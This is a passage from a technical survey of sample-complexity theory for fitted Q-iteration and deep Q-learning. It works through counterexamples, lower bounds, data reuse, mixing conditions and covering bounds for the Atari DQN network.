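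That is true of any single network, but the theorem requires smoothness constants that do not depend on n, and here they depend on the network. Even with weights between −1 and 1, a layer can double a signal by adding two copies of it, so a network with 20 layers and a few units per layer can have a slope of about a million. The depth in the theorem grows at least like log n, so the largest slope in the class grows at least like a power of n. The assumption then fails even for an action that leaves the state unchanged, because Tf can be almost as steep as f.

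To see the effect on the rate, let B be the largest slope of any target. Repeating the balance of the two errors for Lipschitz functions gives a root-mean-square error of order

(B^r / n)^(1/(2 + r))

This shrinks only if B grows more slowly than n^(1/r), which is about 32 for a million samples and r = 4. The stated rate therefore does not follow for deterministic transitions.

A slower rate still holds when the transitions do not spread states apart too quickly. Suppose h increases distances by a factor of at most Λ, and every network in the class has slope at most B. The slope of Tf is then at most the slope of R plus γΛB. If γΛ is below 1, we can choose B large enough that this sum never exceeds B, and the constants stay fixed as n grows. If networks with limited slopes approximate Lipschitz functions as well as unrestricted networks do, the rate is n^(−1/(2 + r)). Smoother rewards and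 transitions do not improve it, because the maximum over actions creates kinks that nothing smooths out.

If γΛ exceeds 1, the targets can become steeper in every round. Dong and colleagues (2020), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, construct processes with a one-dimensional state and simple dynamics whose optimal Q-functions are extremely complex. The tent map, which sends s to 2s if s is at most 1/2 and to 2 − 2s otherwise, shows how this can happen. Let there be a single action, with reward s. Then

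Q*(s) = s + γ · h(s) + γ² · h(h(s)) + …

Each application of h doubles both the number of linear pieces and their slopes. With γ = 0.99, 21 rounds of exact value iteration produce a function with about a million pieces and a slope of 1.7 million near s = 0. The limit Q* has a Hölder exponent of only log(1/γ)/log 2, or about 0.0145.

A deep network can represent the iterates with few parameters, since every few layers can fold the function once more. Learning them is much harder if h is known only to be Lipschitz. A million evenly spread transitions leave gaps of about one millionth, within which h could deviate slightly from the tent shape. The map doubles a small error at every step, so after about 20 steps a prediction of the state is useless. At γ = 0.99, 82% of the discounted weight lies beyond that point, and the discounted sum of those later rewards has a standard deviation of about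 1.7. No method can predict the value of a typical new state with an error much smaller than 1.7.

Halving the error would require predicting about 69 steps further ahead, and therefore 2^69 (about 6 × 10^20) times as much data. At the n^(−1/3) rate for Lipschitz functions of one variable, it would require 8 times as much. The tent map keeps uniformly distributed states uniformly distributed, so poor coverage does not explain the difference. The stated rate is therefore false, not just unproved, for Lipschitz deterministic transitions in general.

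### Divergence with a class that contains Q*

Without completeness, fitted Q-iteration can diverge even if the class contains Q* and data are unlimited. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result of this kind by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. The following version has two states, u and v, and one action. The process moves from u to v with a reward of −8, then stays at v with a reward of 2 per step. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 10 at u and 20 at v.

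Let the class contain the functions with value θ at u and 2θ at v. It includes the true Q-function, at θ = 10. Suppose that half the data come from each state, and start from θ = 0. The targets are

- −8 + 1.8θ at u
- 2 + 1.8θ at v

The least-squares fit is one fifth of the sum of the target at u and twice the target at v, which gives

new θ = −0.8 + 1.08θ

The distance from the correct value therefore grows by 8% in every round. The estimates of θ are 0, −0.8, −1.66, −2.60 and so on, reaching about −459 after 50 rounds. If an agent used these estimates to choose between entering v and stopping with nothing, it would stop and give up a value of 20.

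The regression step causes the divergence here, not poor coverage or the Bellman operator. Each state supplies half the data, and exact updates would reduce the largest error by 10% per round. In the first round the exact update is −8 at u and 2 at v, and no function in the class comes close to both values. The best fit is −0.8 and −1.6, which turns a correct positive value at v into a negative one. A class with separate entries for u and v would be complete, and the iteration would converge.

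The error-propagation theorem still holds in this example, but the one-step errors grow each round, so its bound grows too. Actual networks are far more flexible than this class, and how often they diverge is an empirical question.

### What the lower bounds rule out

The example concerns one algorithm, and another algorithm might succeed with the same data and function class. A lower bound has to apply to every algorithm to show that stronger assumptions are unavoidable.

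With completeness, the amount of data needed is moderate. Chen and Jiang prove that for a complete class of N functions, fitted Q-iteration loses at most ε · V_max if n is of order

C · log N / (ε² · (1 − γ)⁴)

Here C is the largest density ratio between any distribution a policy can reach and the data distribution. The number of states does not appear.

Chen and Jiang also prove that if the dynamics are unrestricted, no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy from a polynomial number of samples, even with the most favourable data distribution. For example, a tree with 20 successive choices between two actions has about a million endpoints. Any data distribution gives at least one of them a probability of a millionth or less, and that endpoint may hold the only reward. This lower bound on the number of samples shows that good coverage requires some restriction on the dynamics, but it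 does not show that completeness is necessary. Chen and Jiang conjecture that realizability and a bounded C are not enough on their own, but they do not prove it.

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. For any γ between 1/2 and 1 and any S of at least 9, they construct a family of processes with at most S states, two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and C at most 16. A class of only two functions contains the Q-function of every policy in every process of the family, which is much more than realizability requires. Even so, any algorithm given fewer than a constant times S^(1/3) samples returns a policy whose value, on some process in the family, is below the optimum by at least a constant times 1/(1 − γ). With 10^18 states, that threshold is a constant times a million samples.

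The theorem rules out any guarantee in which the required sample size depends only on the accuracy, the horizon, C and log N. Assuming an action gap does not help, because the best action in these processes is already better than the other by a constant margin. The difficulty comes from data on states that no policy can reach. There are so many states that a learner cannot tell from the sample how these differ from the relevant ones.

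A natural objection is that data from real agents contain only reachable states. Foster and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for data that a mixture of policies could have produced. For any C of at least 64, an algorithm needs at least a constant times the smallest of these three numbers:

- S^(1/3) / (log S)²
- 2^(C/32)
- 2^(1/(1 − γ))

This rules out a guarantee that is polynomial in C and the horizon and independent of S. The theorem is weak for moderate C, since 2^(C/32) is only 4 at C = 64 and does not reach a million until about C = 640.

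These theorems show that realizability and a bounded C are not enough for polynomial sample complexity, but another condition could replace completeness. Lee and Ryu therefore overstate the result when they describe this work as showing that polynomial sample complexity is impossible without completeness. The theorems also do not conflict with the regression rates for smooth transitions, because smoothness excludes families of processes in which nearby states behave in unrelated ways.

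### Averaging over groups of states

Xie and Jiang's tournament method, from *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, assumes stronger data coverage instead of completeness. It starts from a list of candidate functions that includes Q* and compares them in pairs.

To compare f and g, the method rounds their values and groups state-action pairs that have the same rounded value under f and the same rounded value under g. It then applies T to f and averages the result within each group. Averaging never increases the largest gap between two functions, so the combined operation is still a contraction in the sup-norm, unlike the regression in the two-state example. If f or g is Q*, then Q* is almost constant on each group, so the operation's only fixed point is close to Q*.

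The method measures the distance between each candidate f and its averaged update for every opponent, then selects the candidate whose largest distance is smallest. Q* has a small distance for every opponent, whereas a poor candidate has a large distance at least when its opponent is Q*.

The number of groups does not depend on the number of state variables. Rounding to 1% of the range of values gives at most 100 × 100 = 10,000 groups. A relative accuracy of ε requires about 1/ε² groups, and estimating all their averages to within ε takes about 1/ε⁴ samples, compared with 1/ε² under completeness. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates, so the method is practical for choosing among ten trained networks but not for searching a whole network class. For example, a cover of a class with 1,000 weights contains e^9210 functions if its metric entropy is 9,210.

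Xie and Jiang's coverage condition bounds the density of the next state relative to the data distribution for every state-action pair, including pairs that no policy reaches. Deterministic transitions on continuous states violate this condition.

Bellman calibration also averages over groups, but it corrects an existing estimate of a fixed policy's values. It groups states with similar predicted values and replaces each prediction with the group's average Bellman target. Morimura (2026) explains in *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* that this requires neither completeness nor an accurate initial estimate, but it cannot correct errors that differ between states with the same prediction. Morimura instead groups states by an estimate of the prediction error. If that estimate comes from one-step temporal differences, the error bound again contains an inherent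 Bellman error, but only for functions of the estimated error.

### Changing the weights in the regression

In the two-state example, whether the iteration converges depends on how much data comes from each state. It would converge if v supplied more than two thirds of the data, because the fit would then be weighted toward the state where the process spends its time. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) turns this effect into a general method for evaluating a fixed policy.

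The method weights each squared error in the regression by the ratio of a distribution d to the data distribution. Here d is the distribution of state-action pairs reached by following the policy from the states in the data, with the pairs reached after t steps weighted in proportion to λ^t, for some λ between γ² and 1. By construction, d is at least λ times the distribution that results from starting at d and following the policy for one more step, so that step increases the mean square of any function by a factor of at most 1/λ. A Bellman update therefore multiplies the root-mean-square distance between two functions under d by at most γ/√λ, which is below 1. Projecting onto a convex class never increases distances in this norm, so the whole iteration is a contraction, whether or not the class is complete.

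In the example, λ = γ = 0.9 gives v a weight of 0.95. The error in θ then shrinks by about 9% per round instead of growing by 8%. The general theorem guarantees a reduction of about 5%. If the class does not contain the policy's Q-function, the limit's distance from that Q-function is at most 1/(1 − γ/√λ) times the distance from the best function in the class. This factor is about 200 when λ = γ = 0.99.

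In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the weights. Van der Laan and Kallus show that errors in the weights matter only in combination with the part of the Bellman update that the class cannot represent. With good coverage, it is enough for one class to contain the policy's Q-function and another to contain the correct weights. This is consistent with the lower bounds because the condition on the weights is an additional assumption.

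They tested the method on a version of pole balancing with random transitions and γ = 0.98, using 50 datasets of 25,000 transitions each. Estimated weights reduced the average error in the policy's value from 6.00 to 5.15 and gave a better estimate in 44 of the 50 datasets.

The proof requires a convex class, which excludes ordinary neural networks of fixed size. It also requires a fixed policy. In fitted Q-iteration the greedy policy can change after every regression, so no single distribution d has the necessary property for all rounds.

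## Replayed and reused data

The one-step theorem assumes a suitable function class, n independent transitions, and a function Q that does not depend on those transitions. Deep Q-learning violates the second assumption because its replay buffer stores trajectories, in which each transition starts where the previous one ended. It violates the third because it reuses transitions many times, so the target network was already trained on data used in the next fit.

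### Targets that depend on the data

Suppose 1,000 stored transitions start from the same state-action pair, earn no reward and lead to next states drawn uniformly from the unit interval. Let the maximum of Q over actions lie between 0 and 1. If Q does not depend on these transitions, their average target estimates TQ at that pair with a standard error of at most 0.016. But if Q came from an earlier fit to the same data, its maximum over actions could be 1 in a tiny interval around each observed next state and 0 elsewhere. Every target would then equal γ, although TQ would be almost zero.

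Trajectories make this kind of error more likely, because each next state is also an input to the regression. If the network fits noise at that input, then in the next round the noise enters the target of the preceding transition.

Nguyen-Tang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *On Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Deep ReLU Networks*, found that a 2019 analysis by Le and colleagues reused data but relied on the identity E(Y | X) = TQ(X), which does not hold when data is reused.

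The remedy is a bound that holds for every possible Q at once, and therefore for whichever Q the earlier regressions produce. For any fixed function g in the class, the noise in the targets computed from g still averages to zero. The proof for independent data bounds how closely each element of a δ-cover can follow the noise from one such g. With reuse, it has to do this for every g. Replacing g with the nearest element of the same cover changes each target, and also Tg, by at most γδ. It is therefore enough to consider N_δ choices of g and N_δ choices of the fitted function, or N_δ² pairs, and

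log(N_δ²) = 2 · log N_δ

So reuse only doubles the metric entropy in the estimation error. The spiky functions in the example are consistent with this, because a class that contains all of them has an enormous covering number. The sup-norm is also useful because the targets evaluate Q at next states, which may be rare among the regression inputs.

In return, all K regressions can use a single sample, and the bound covers the largest of the K errors. At γ = 0.99, drawing a million fresh transitions for each of about 1,050 rounds would take about a billion transitions, while this argument gives a comparable guarantee with roughly two million reused ones. Chen and Jiang's bound for finite classes uses the same idea.

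### Data reuse in Besov spaces

Nguyen-Tang and colleagues call the idea double uniform convergence and apply it to targets with Besov smoothness. Roughly, a function has Besov smoothness α if its oscillations over distance t shrink like t^α on average over the inputs, whereas Hölder smoothness requires this even at the worst input. A Besov function can therefore have a few sharp spikes and be smooth elsewhere.

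Let d be the number of state and action variables, H = 1/(1 − γ), and κ the largest density ratio between any distribution that policies can reach and the data. With rewards scaled so that Q-functions lie between 0 and 1, fitted Q-iteration on one reused dataset achieves a policy loss of ε, up to logarithmic factors, with

κ^(1 + d/α) · H^(4 + 4d/α) · ε^(−2 − 2d/α)

transitions. The theorem still assumes that these transitions are independent of each other. It also requires α to exceed at least d/2. With α = 3 and d = 4, halving the loss takes 25 times as much data, compared with 10 times at the optimal rate for regression. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave open whether a lower bound for reused data would explain it.

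For Hölder targets, reusing data does not cause the gap, because counting pairs of cover elements leaves the regression rate unchanged, which gives the last row of the table. The table omits κ and logarithmic factors.

| Use of the data | Transitions needed | Data needed to halve the loss, α = 3, d = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample for each regression (Fan and colleagues) | H^(5 + 2d/α) · ε^(−2 − d/α) | 10 times |
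| One reused sample (Nguyen-Tang and colleagues) | H^(4 + 4d/α) · ε^(−2 − 2d/α) | 25 times |
| One reused sample, counting pairs | H^(4 + 2d/α) · ε^(−2 − d/α) | 10 times |

Dividing one of the bounds in the first two rows by the other shows that Nguyen-Tang and colleagues' bound is better when log H exceeds d/(α − 2d) · log(1/ε). They state this condition with H instead of log H and consider it easy to satisfy, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001 as typical values. At those values, the condition on log H requires α to be greater than 3.5d, or 14 for four input variables. For less smooth targets, their bound requires more data than the method that uses each transition only once.

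### How quickly a trajectory forgets its past

Even with a fixed Q, consecutive transitions provide less information than independent ones. Mixing conditions limit this problem by requiring the process's dependence on its past to fade over time. Halgryn and colleagues use τ-mixing, which compares the distribution of the state-action pair k steps ahead, given everything that has happened so far, with its distribution without that information. The average Wasserstein distance between the two is τ(k), where the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A process is exponentially τ-mixing if, for some positive constants C and c, τ(k) is at most C · e^(−ck) for every k.

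Many results use the stronger condition of β-mixing, where β is unrelated to the smoothness β. It measures the largest difference in the probability of any event, regardless of the distance between outcomes.

The difference is clear in a process whose state x moves to x/2 or (x + 1)/2 with equal probability at each step. In the long run, the states are uniform on the unit interval. After k steps from a known start, there are 2^k equally likely positions, spaced 2^(−k) apart. Probability has to move only a short distance to make this distribution uniform, so τ(k) = 2^(−k)/3, or about 0.0003 after ten steps. The β-mixing coefficient stays at 1 for every k, because the distribution after k steps puts all its probability on a finite set of positions, and that set has probability 0 under the uniform distribution.

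β-mixing also fails for any agent with finitely many actions in a deterministic environment if the agent's long-run distribution over states is continuous. τ-mixing can still hold in such environments.

Replay preserves this decay in dependence. Halgryn and colleagues show that if a sampler returns distinct transitions in time order, two transitions k places apart in the batch are at least k steps apart in the trajectory. Dependence therefore decays at least as fast in the batch as in the trajectory. A program doesn't have to sort its batches, because the squared loss is the same in any order.

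### The theorem for dependent data

For fully connected ReLU networks and exponentially τ-mixing data, Halgryn and colleagues prove that the root-mean-square one-step error is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

n^(−β/(2β + 2r))

compared with n^(−β/(2β + r)) for independent data. It is as if the number of state variables had doubled. With β = 2 and r = 4, halving the error takes 64 times as much data instead of 16. At a million samples, the two rates give 0.1 and 0.032, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem also covers compositions of smooth functions, and it can replace r with the intrinsic dimension of the states. For example, if 100 sensor readings vary smoothly with four underlying quantities, r can be 4.

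The theorem treats Q as fixed, so it covers dependent samples but not reused ones. It also assumes that one fixed policy collected the data. In the theorem, n is the size of one minibatch, and the algorithm solves the least-squares problem on it exactly. DQN instead takes one gradient step per minibatch. Its minibatches are also typically small, and at n = 128, with β = 2 and r = 4, the rate gives only 0.45.

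Another assumption is that the noise in the targets is independent of the state and action. Bellman targets generally violate it unless rewards and transitions are deterministic, because the size of their noise varies across state-action pairs.

### Where the proof loses accuracy

Halgryn and colleagues attribute the slower rate to a smaller effective sample size, since nearby transitions contain overlapping information. But their own calculation shows that the effective sample size falls only by a logarithmic factor. They divide the trajectory into blocks long enough to make the dependence between distant blocks negligible, then count the blocks. Under exponential mixing, the necessary length grows like log n. For example, if τ(k) = e^(−0.1k) and n is a million, blocks of 50 steps are enough, which leaves 20,000 blocks. This is a large reduction, but it barely affects the exponent of the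 rate.

The exponent changes because the metric entropy enters the estimation error squared. For independent data, this error is of order V_max² · log N_δ / n. For τ-mixing data, their bound has

V_max² · (log N_δ)² · (log n)/n

The square comes from the concentration inequality for τ-mixing data, taken from Liu and colleagues, which has a tail that falls only like e^(−t), up to constants. For independent data, tails of the form e^(−t²/2) gave a margin of about √(2 · log N_δ) standard deviations for the whole cover. With the slower tail, the margin is about log N_δ. It rises from 4.3 to 9.2 for a cover of 10,000 functions, and from 166 to 13,816 for the network with 1,000 weights and a million samples.

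A network with about N weights has a squared approximation error of N^(−2β/r), and its squared estimation error is now about N²/n instead of N/n. The two errors are equal when N = n^(r/(2β + 2r)), which gives the exponent in the theorem's rate. With β = 2, r = 4 and a million samples, the best N falls from 1,000 to 100.

The square makes the estimation term much larger at realistic sample sizes. With a million samples, the term for the 1,000-weight network is about 2,600 · V_max² before constants, compared with 0.014 · V_max² for independent data. With that many samples, the term is below V_max² only for networks with fewer than about 20 weights.

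The proof also treats the networks' largest slope as a constant, although this slope can grow with n. The slope affects the effective sample size only through its logarithm, but it also enters other constants that the theorem does not track.

### Whether dependent data must be slower

A lower bound for dependent data would settle whether the slower rate is unavoidable. Independent samples are a special case of mixing data, so Stone's lower bound still applies, but it only rules out rates faster than n^(−β/(2β + r)). *Minimax optimality of deep neural networks on dependent data via PAC-Bayes bounds* (2024) compares its upper bounds with the known lower bound for compositions with Gaussian noise. Neither lower bound shows that dependence makes the exponent worse.

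Upper bounds under stronger mixing conditions suggest that dependence need not slow convergence much. For exponentially β-mixing data, *Statistical Properties of Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Data* (2024) obtains the rate for independent data up to a logarithmic factor, but its rates are slower when mixing is only polynomial. In *Deep regression learning from dependent observations with minimum error entropy principle*, Kengne and Wade (2026) also match the known lower bound up to a logarithm when the errors are Gaussian. They assume strong mixing, which is weaker than β-mixing but stronger than τ-mixing, and use a loss other than least squares. According to *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026), Ma and Safikhani showed in 2022 that least squares with deep networks can exploit compositional structure in the regression function under exponential β-mixing.

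β-mixing helps because it allows the proof to replace well-separated blocks with fully independent ones, at the cost of a small probability of error. Bernstein's inequality then applies to the blocks, and the metric entropy enters only once. Even the loss of sample size from blocking can be too pessimistic. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, note that dividing n by the block length k corresponds to the worst case, in which every observation appears k times. For the squared loss and many function classes, including bounded classes of smooth functions, they prove a bound whose leading term does not depend directly on the mixing time. Slow mixing affects only terms that become negligible with enough data.

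When the function class is large, even stronger dependence can leave the convergence rate unchanged. *Trade-off Between Dependence and Complexity for Nonparametric Learning* (Deb and Mukherjee, 2024) bounds the largest gap between a sample average and the true mean over a function class. If the β-mixing coefficient at lag k falls only like 1/√k, the bound for Lipschitz functions of one variable is n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−1/2) for independent data. For Lipschitz functions of four variables, the gap is still of order n^(−1/4), as it is for independent data, because the size of the class limits the rate more than dependence does.

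These results do not cover processes that are τ-mixing but not strongly mixing, such as the coin-flipping process. For Bellman regression, however, a different argument that treats the noise and the inputs separately gives the faster rate for these processes too.

Given the current state and action, the next state does not depend on the earlier trajectory. With a fixed Q, the noise in each target therefore has mean zero given everything that happened before. Such noise terms are called martingale differences. If they are bounded, their sums have tails of the form e^(−t²/2) however slowly the process mixes, and the noise may depend on the state and action. Ziemann and colleagues describe this as the usual way to avoid a loss of sample size with the squared loss.

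Mixing matters only for the comparison between the sampled inputs and new ones. Take every m-th transition. Under τ-mixing, we can replace the inputs of these transitions with independent copies that are, on average, within τ(m) of the originals. If B is the largest slope of any network or target, this changes the average squared error by at most a constant times V_max · B · τ(m). With exponential mixing, a spacing m of order log(B · n) makes the change negligible. Bernstein's inequality then applies to each of the m interleaved subsequences, and the estimation error is of order

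V_max² · m · log N_δ / n

For networks whose depth grows like log n and whose weights grow at most like a power of n, log B is at most of order (log n)². The exponent is therefore the same as for independent data, and the slower rate comes from the proof. Slow mixing can still increase the amount of data needed, because m is inversely proportional to the decay rate c. If c is ten times smaller, the same guarantee requires about ten times as much data.

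| Analysis | Dependence between samples | Regression targets | Root-mean-square rate, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | None | Q independent of the sample | n^(−β/(2β + r)) |
| Nguyen-Tang and colleagues | None | Q fitted to the same sample | n^(−β/(2β + 2r)) |
| Halgryn and colleagues | Exponential τ-mixing | Q independent of the sample | n^(−β/(2β + 2r)) |
| *Statistical Properties of Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Data* | Exponential β-mixing | Ordinary regression | n^(−β/(2β + r)) |

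For Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, β stands for Besov smoothness and r includes the action variables.

Some analyses allow for both dependence and reuse. Lin and colleagues assume that trajectories are independent and that transitions within each one are exponentially β-mixing. Their regression bounds hold for every Bellman target the algorithm could compute, so they apply to the targets it actually computes. *Over-parameterized Deep Nonparametric Regression for Dependent Data* (Feng, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) also analyzes fitted Q-iteration, with networks that have more weights than data points.

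### Measurements on three environments

Halgryn and colleagues measured dependence in three standard test environments. In CartPole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, in FrozenLake it crosses a grid with holes, and in LunarLander it lands a spacecraft. They trained a DQN agent with two hidden layers of 256 units in each environment, using γ = 0.99 and minibatches of 128 transitions. They examined the minibatches from training and 500 trajectories recorded from the trained agent acting without random exploration.

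Their estimator is a computable substitute for τ(k). For each state-action pair in a sequence, it finds the 20 most similar pairs and takes the outcome k steps after each. It then computes the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of these outcomes and the distribution of all outcomes at that lag. The score is the largest such distance in the sequence, minus the largest distance found after randomly shuffling the outcomes. The subtraction is necessary because 20 outcomes would differ somewhat from the full set even without dependence.

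The trajectories showed clear dependence at short lags in all three environments. This dependence decayed fairly quickly in FrozenLake and LunarLander, roughly as exponential mixing predicts, but much more slowly in CartPole, where the evidence for exponential mixing is therefore weaker. Within minibatches, dependence decayed approximately exponentially in all three environments.

The scores are only a rough guide to τ(k). The estimator conditions on one earlier state-action pair instead of the whole past, which tends to lower the score, but it takes the largest distance instead of the average, which raises it. In the minibatches, the score drops to zero at lag 107 only because so few pairs remain that all of them count as neighbours. The results for each environment come from a single training run.

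The minibatches also differ from those in ordinary DQN, which draws each transition uniformly from the buffer and can draw the same one twice. Two copies of a transition are completely dependent, so the guarantee for distinct transitions does not apply. With 128 draws from CartPole's buffer of 100,000 transitions, only about 8% of batches would contain a repeat, and sampling without replacement would eliminate repeats.

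Halgryn and colleagues instead used a block sampler, which takes several runs of consecutive transitions separated by short gaps. In their theory's notation, their settings give blocks of 42 transitions with gaps of 2, so a batch of 128 spans only 134 steps of the buffer. Their description of the experiments could also mean blocks of 2 with gaps of 42, so that a batch would span about 2,800 steps. Uniform sampling from CartPole's full buffer would put neighbouring samples about 780 steps apart on average, so dependence within a batch would probably be much weaker than they measured.

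## Networks with more weights than data

Even if replayed transitions were independent, the one-step theorem would give a useful bound only if the metric entropy were well below the number of transitions. The 2015 Atari agent had about 1.7 million weights and a buffer of a million transitions, so it is far from meeting this condition.

### The Atari network in the covering bound

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues describe the agent in the DQN paper, *Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015). The network's input is four screen images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Three convolutional layers process the images, followed by 512 fully connected units and one output per action. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions on the screen, so it has far fewer weights than connections. With 18 actions, the network has this shape:

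| Layer | Units | Inputs per unit | Weights and shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 12,800 | 256 | 8,224 |
| Convolution 2 | 5,184 | 512 | 32,832 |
| Convolution 3 | 3,136 | 576 | 36,928 |
| Fully connected | 512 | 3,136 | 1,606,144 |
| Output | 18 | 512 | 9,234 |

The network has 1,693,362 weights. Under the covering bound, each weight adds log(2(L + 1)D²/δ) to the metric entropy, where D is found by adding one to each layer's width and multiplying the results. With L = 4 and δ = 10^(−6), this logarithm is about 87, so the metric entropy is about 1.5 × 10^8. Dividing by a million transitions gives an estimation error of about 147 · V_max² before constants. Here D excludes the input layer, as it does in Fan and colleagues' work. Including that layer would raise the estimation error to 181 · V_max².

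The calculation counts each shared weight once, because rounding it fixes all its copies. Counting all 9.4 million connections separately would make the result more than five times as large. The bound is still looser than necessary for this network, because it allows every unit to receive input from the whole previous layer and treats the positions of the nonzero weights as unknown. A cover designed for the actual network can drop both assumptions. D² then becomes the product, over the layers, of one plus the number of inputs per unit, which is about 1.2 × 10^14. Each weight adds about 49, and the estimation error falls to 82 · V_max².

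Both figures assume that no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value, although DQN has no such limit. A limit of B adds 5 · log B to the entropy per weight, so B = 10 would raise the figure of 82 to about 102. Both figures also assume that all actions share one network. Using a separate network for each action, as Fan and colleagues do, would multiply the entropy by almost 18.

The agent clips rewards to between −1 and 1 and uses γ = 0.99, so V_max is 100. Even the figure of 82 then corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 900. The bound is therefore vacuous, because two functions with values between −100 and 100 can't differ by more than 200. Ignoring constants, the bound would become informative at about 21 million transitions. With the constant from Schmidt-Hieber's lemma, it would take about six billion, while the agent's training run produced about 50 million.

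A vacuous bound holds whether the agent's estimates are good or bad, so it is not evidence that they were poor or that a smaller network would have done better. It does mean that this argument cannot explain why the agent learned anything useful from its buffer.

A sharper proof may not help when a network has more weights than data, because many settings of the weights can then minimise the squared loss. Feng and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Kohler and Krzyzak, who showed that least squares can be inconsistent in this case, meaning that its error need not vanish as the data grow. A useful theory must therefore limit something other than the number of weights, or determine which network the training procedure selects.

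### Limiting the size of the weights

Linear models show how a bound can ignore the number of weights. Let the prediction be θ · x, where x has p entries and length at most 1, and θ has length at most M. To see how well the model can follow noise, replace the noise with random signs u_i. The best match is

max over θ of (1/n) · Σ u_i (θ · x_i) = (M/n) · ‖Σ u_i x_i‖

The signs are independent, so the sum on the right has an average length of at most √n, and the average match is at most M/√n. This bound does not depend on the number of weights, p. With M = 10 and a million samples, the average match is at most 0.01, even for a model with a billion weights.

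Feng and colleagues use a similar bound for deep ReLU networks. They add up the absolute values of each unit's incoming weights, take the largest sum in each layer, and require the product of these largest sums to be at most M. In hidden layers, each sum also includes the absolute value of the unit's shift, and a largest sum below 1 counts as 1. Splitting a hidden unit into two identical copies and halving their outgoing weights changes neither the network's function nor this product, so adding units does not by itself require a larger M. M also limits the network's slope, which a limit on individual weights controls only loosely.

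Their data come from a stationary, β-mixing trajectory. After dividing it into 2μ blocks, they show that the sample loss differs from the expected loss by at most a constant times

M · √(L + 2 + log(d + 1)) / √μ

plus a term for the remaining dependence between blocks. Here d is the number of state and action variables. Under exponential mixing, μ is smaller than n only by a logarithmic factor.

To represent rougher functions, M must grow. Feng and colleagues prove that networks with norm M can approximate any β-smooth function to within order M^(−β/(d + 1)), provided that the depth is at least of order log M and the width at least of order M^(d/(d + 1)) · log M. There is no upper limit on the width. The squared one-step error is therefore of order

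M^(−2β/(d + 1)) + M/√n

up to logarithms. The two terms are equal when M = n^((d + 1)/(4β + 2d + 2)). Combined with the error-propagation theorem, this bounds the policy's loss by a constant times

φ · γ · R_max / (1 − γ)³ · n^(−β/(4β + 2d + 2))

up to logarithms, plus the usual term that vanishes with the number of rounds. With β = 2 and d = 4, the rate is n^(−1/9), and halving the error takes 512 times as much data. Fan and colleagues' rate for a suitably sized sparse network requires 16 times as much. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) also presents the two results together.

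Part of the difference comes from approximation, because networks with a limited norm approximate less efficiently than networks whose weights are chosen freely. The rest comes from the statistical argument. Feng and colleagues bound the largest gap between sample loss and expected loss over the whole class, which gives M/√n. They do not use the fact that a network close to TQ can fit only a little of the noise. The covering-number proof uses this fact to improve the dependence on n from 1/√n to 1/n.

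They also assume a fresh, independent dataset for each round, Bellman updates with a fixed smoothness constant, and an exact minimiser within the norm limit. Ordinary training does not enforce such a limit. A common initialisation draws the weights of a unit with f inputs uniformly between −1/√f and 1/√f. The sum of their absolute values is then about √f/2, and multiplying across the five layers of the Atari network gives M ≈ 344,000. Dividing by V_max, which puts the outputs on a scale from −1 to 1, reduces M to about 3,400. With a million independent samples, the statistical error term in the bound would still be about 14 · V_max² before constants, which exceeds the largest possible squared error of 4 · V_max².

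So the norm-based bound is also vacuous for a network of this kind, even before training. Under this initialisation, doubling the width of every hidden layer multiplies the norm of each layer after the first by √2. The bound is independent of width only if the individual weights shrink fast enough as the network grows.

### Images with few degrees of freedom

The rate is too slow to be useful for screen images if d is the number of pixels. With β = 2 and d = 28,224, halving the error would take 2^28,229 times as much data. But a screen of Pong depends mainly on six numbers, which are the positions of the two paddles and two coordinates each for the ball's position and velocity.

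Feng and colleagues prove a regression theorem for inputs that lie on a smooth surface of dimension d* within the d-dimensional input space. The exponent in the error rate then contains d* instead of d. With d* = 6 and β = 2, the corresponding rate for Q-iteration would be n^(−1/11), so halving the error would take 2,048 times as much data. The surface's area and curvature affect the required network width and the constants in the bound.

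The proof covers only ordinary regression with a Lipschitz loss. The paper states without proof that similar rates hold for Q-iteration if the state-action pairs always stay on such a surface. Real game screens fit this assumption imperfectly, because pixel values jump when sharp-edged objects move.

### Kernel and two-layer classes

Long, Han and E (2021) obtained a rate that does not depend on the number of state variables, in *An L² Analysis of Reinforcement Learning in High Dimensions with Kernel and Neural Network Approximation*. They study fitted Q-iteration with an explicit penalty on the norm, in episodes of H steps. With n samples for each step, the policy's loss is at most of order

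H³ · |A|^(1/4) · n^(−1/4)

up to logarithms. The exponent agrees with the calculation for linear models. If every Bellman update belongs to the class and has a norm of at most some fixed M, there is no approximation error. The squared error is then of order M/√n, and its square root is of order n^(−1/4). Feng and colleagues' exponent also approaches 1/4 as β grows.

This assumption is strong in high dimensions. Stone's rate n^(−β/(2β + r)) equals n^(−1/4) when β = r/2, so a class of smooth functions allows this rate only if its smoothness β increases with the number of variables r. Two bounded derivatives are enough for r = 4, but r = 100 requires 50. The usual kernels derived from ReLU networks have a similar requirement, and functions with too few derivatives generally have an infinite norm.

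The two-layer class is larger than the corresponding kernel class. It consists of weighted averages of ReLU units with a limit on the total weight, so it contains functions with a kink in any single direction. These functions are outside the kernel class when the input has many variables. But a function that varies sharply in many directions at once may have a norm that grows exponentially with r. As with completeness, the limit on the norm must hold for every possible Bellman update, not only for Q*.

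### What gradient descent finds

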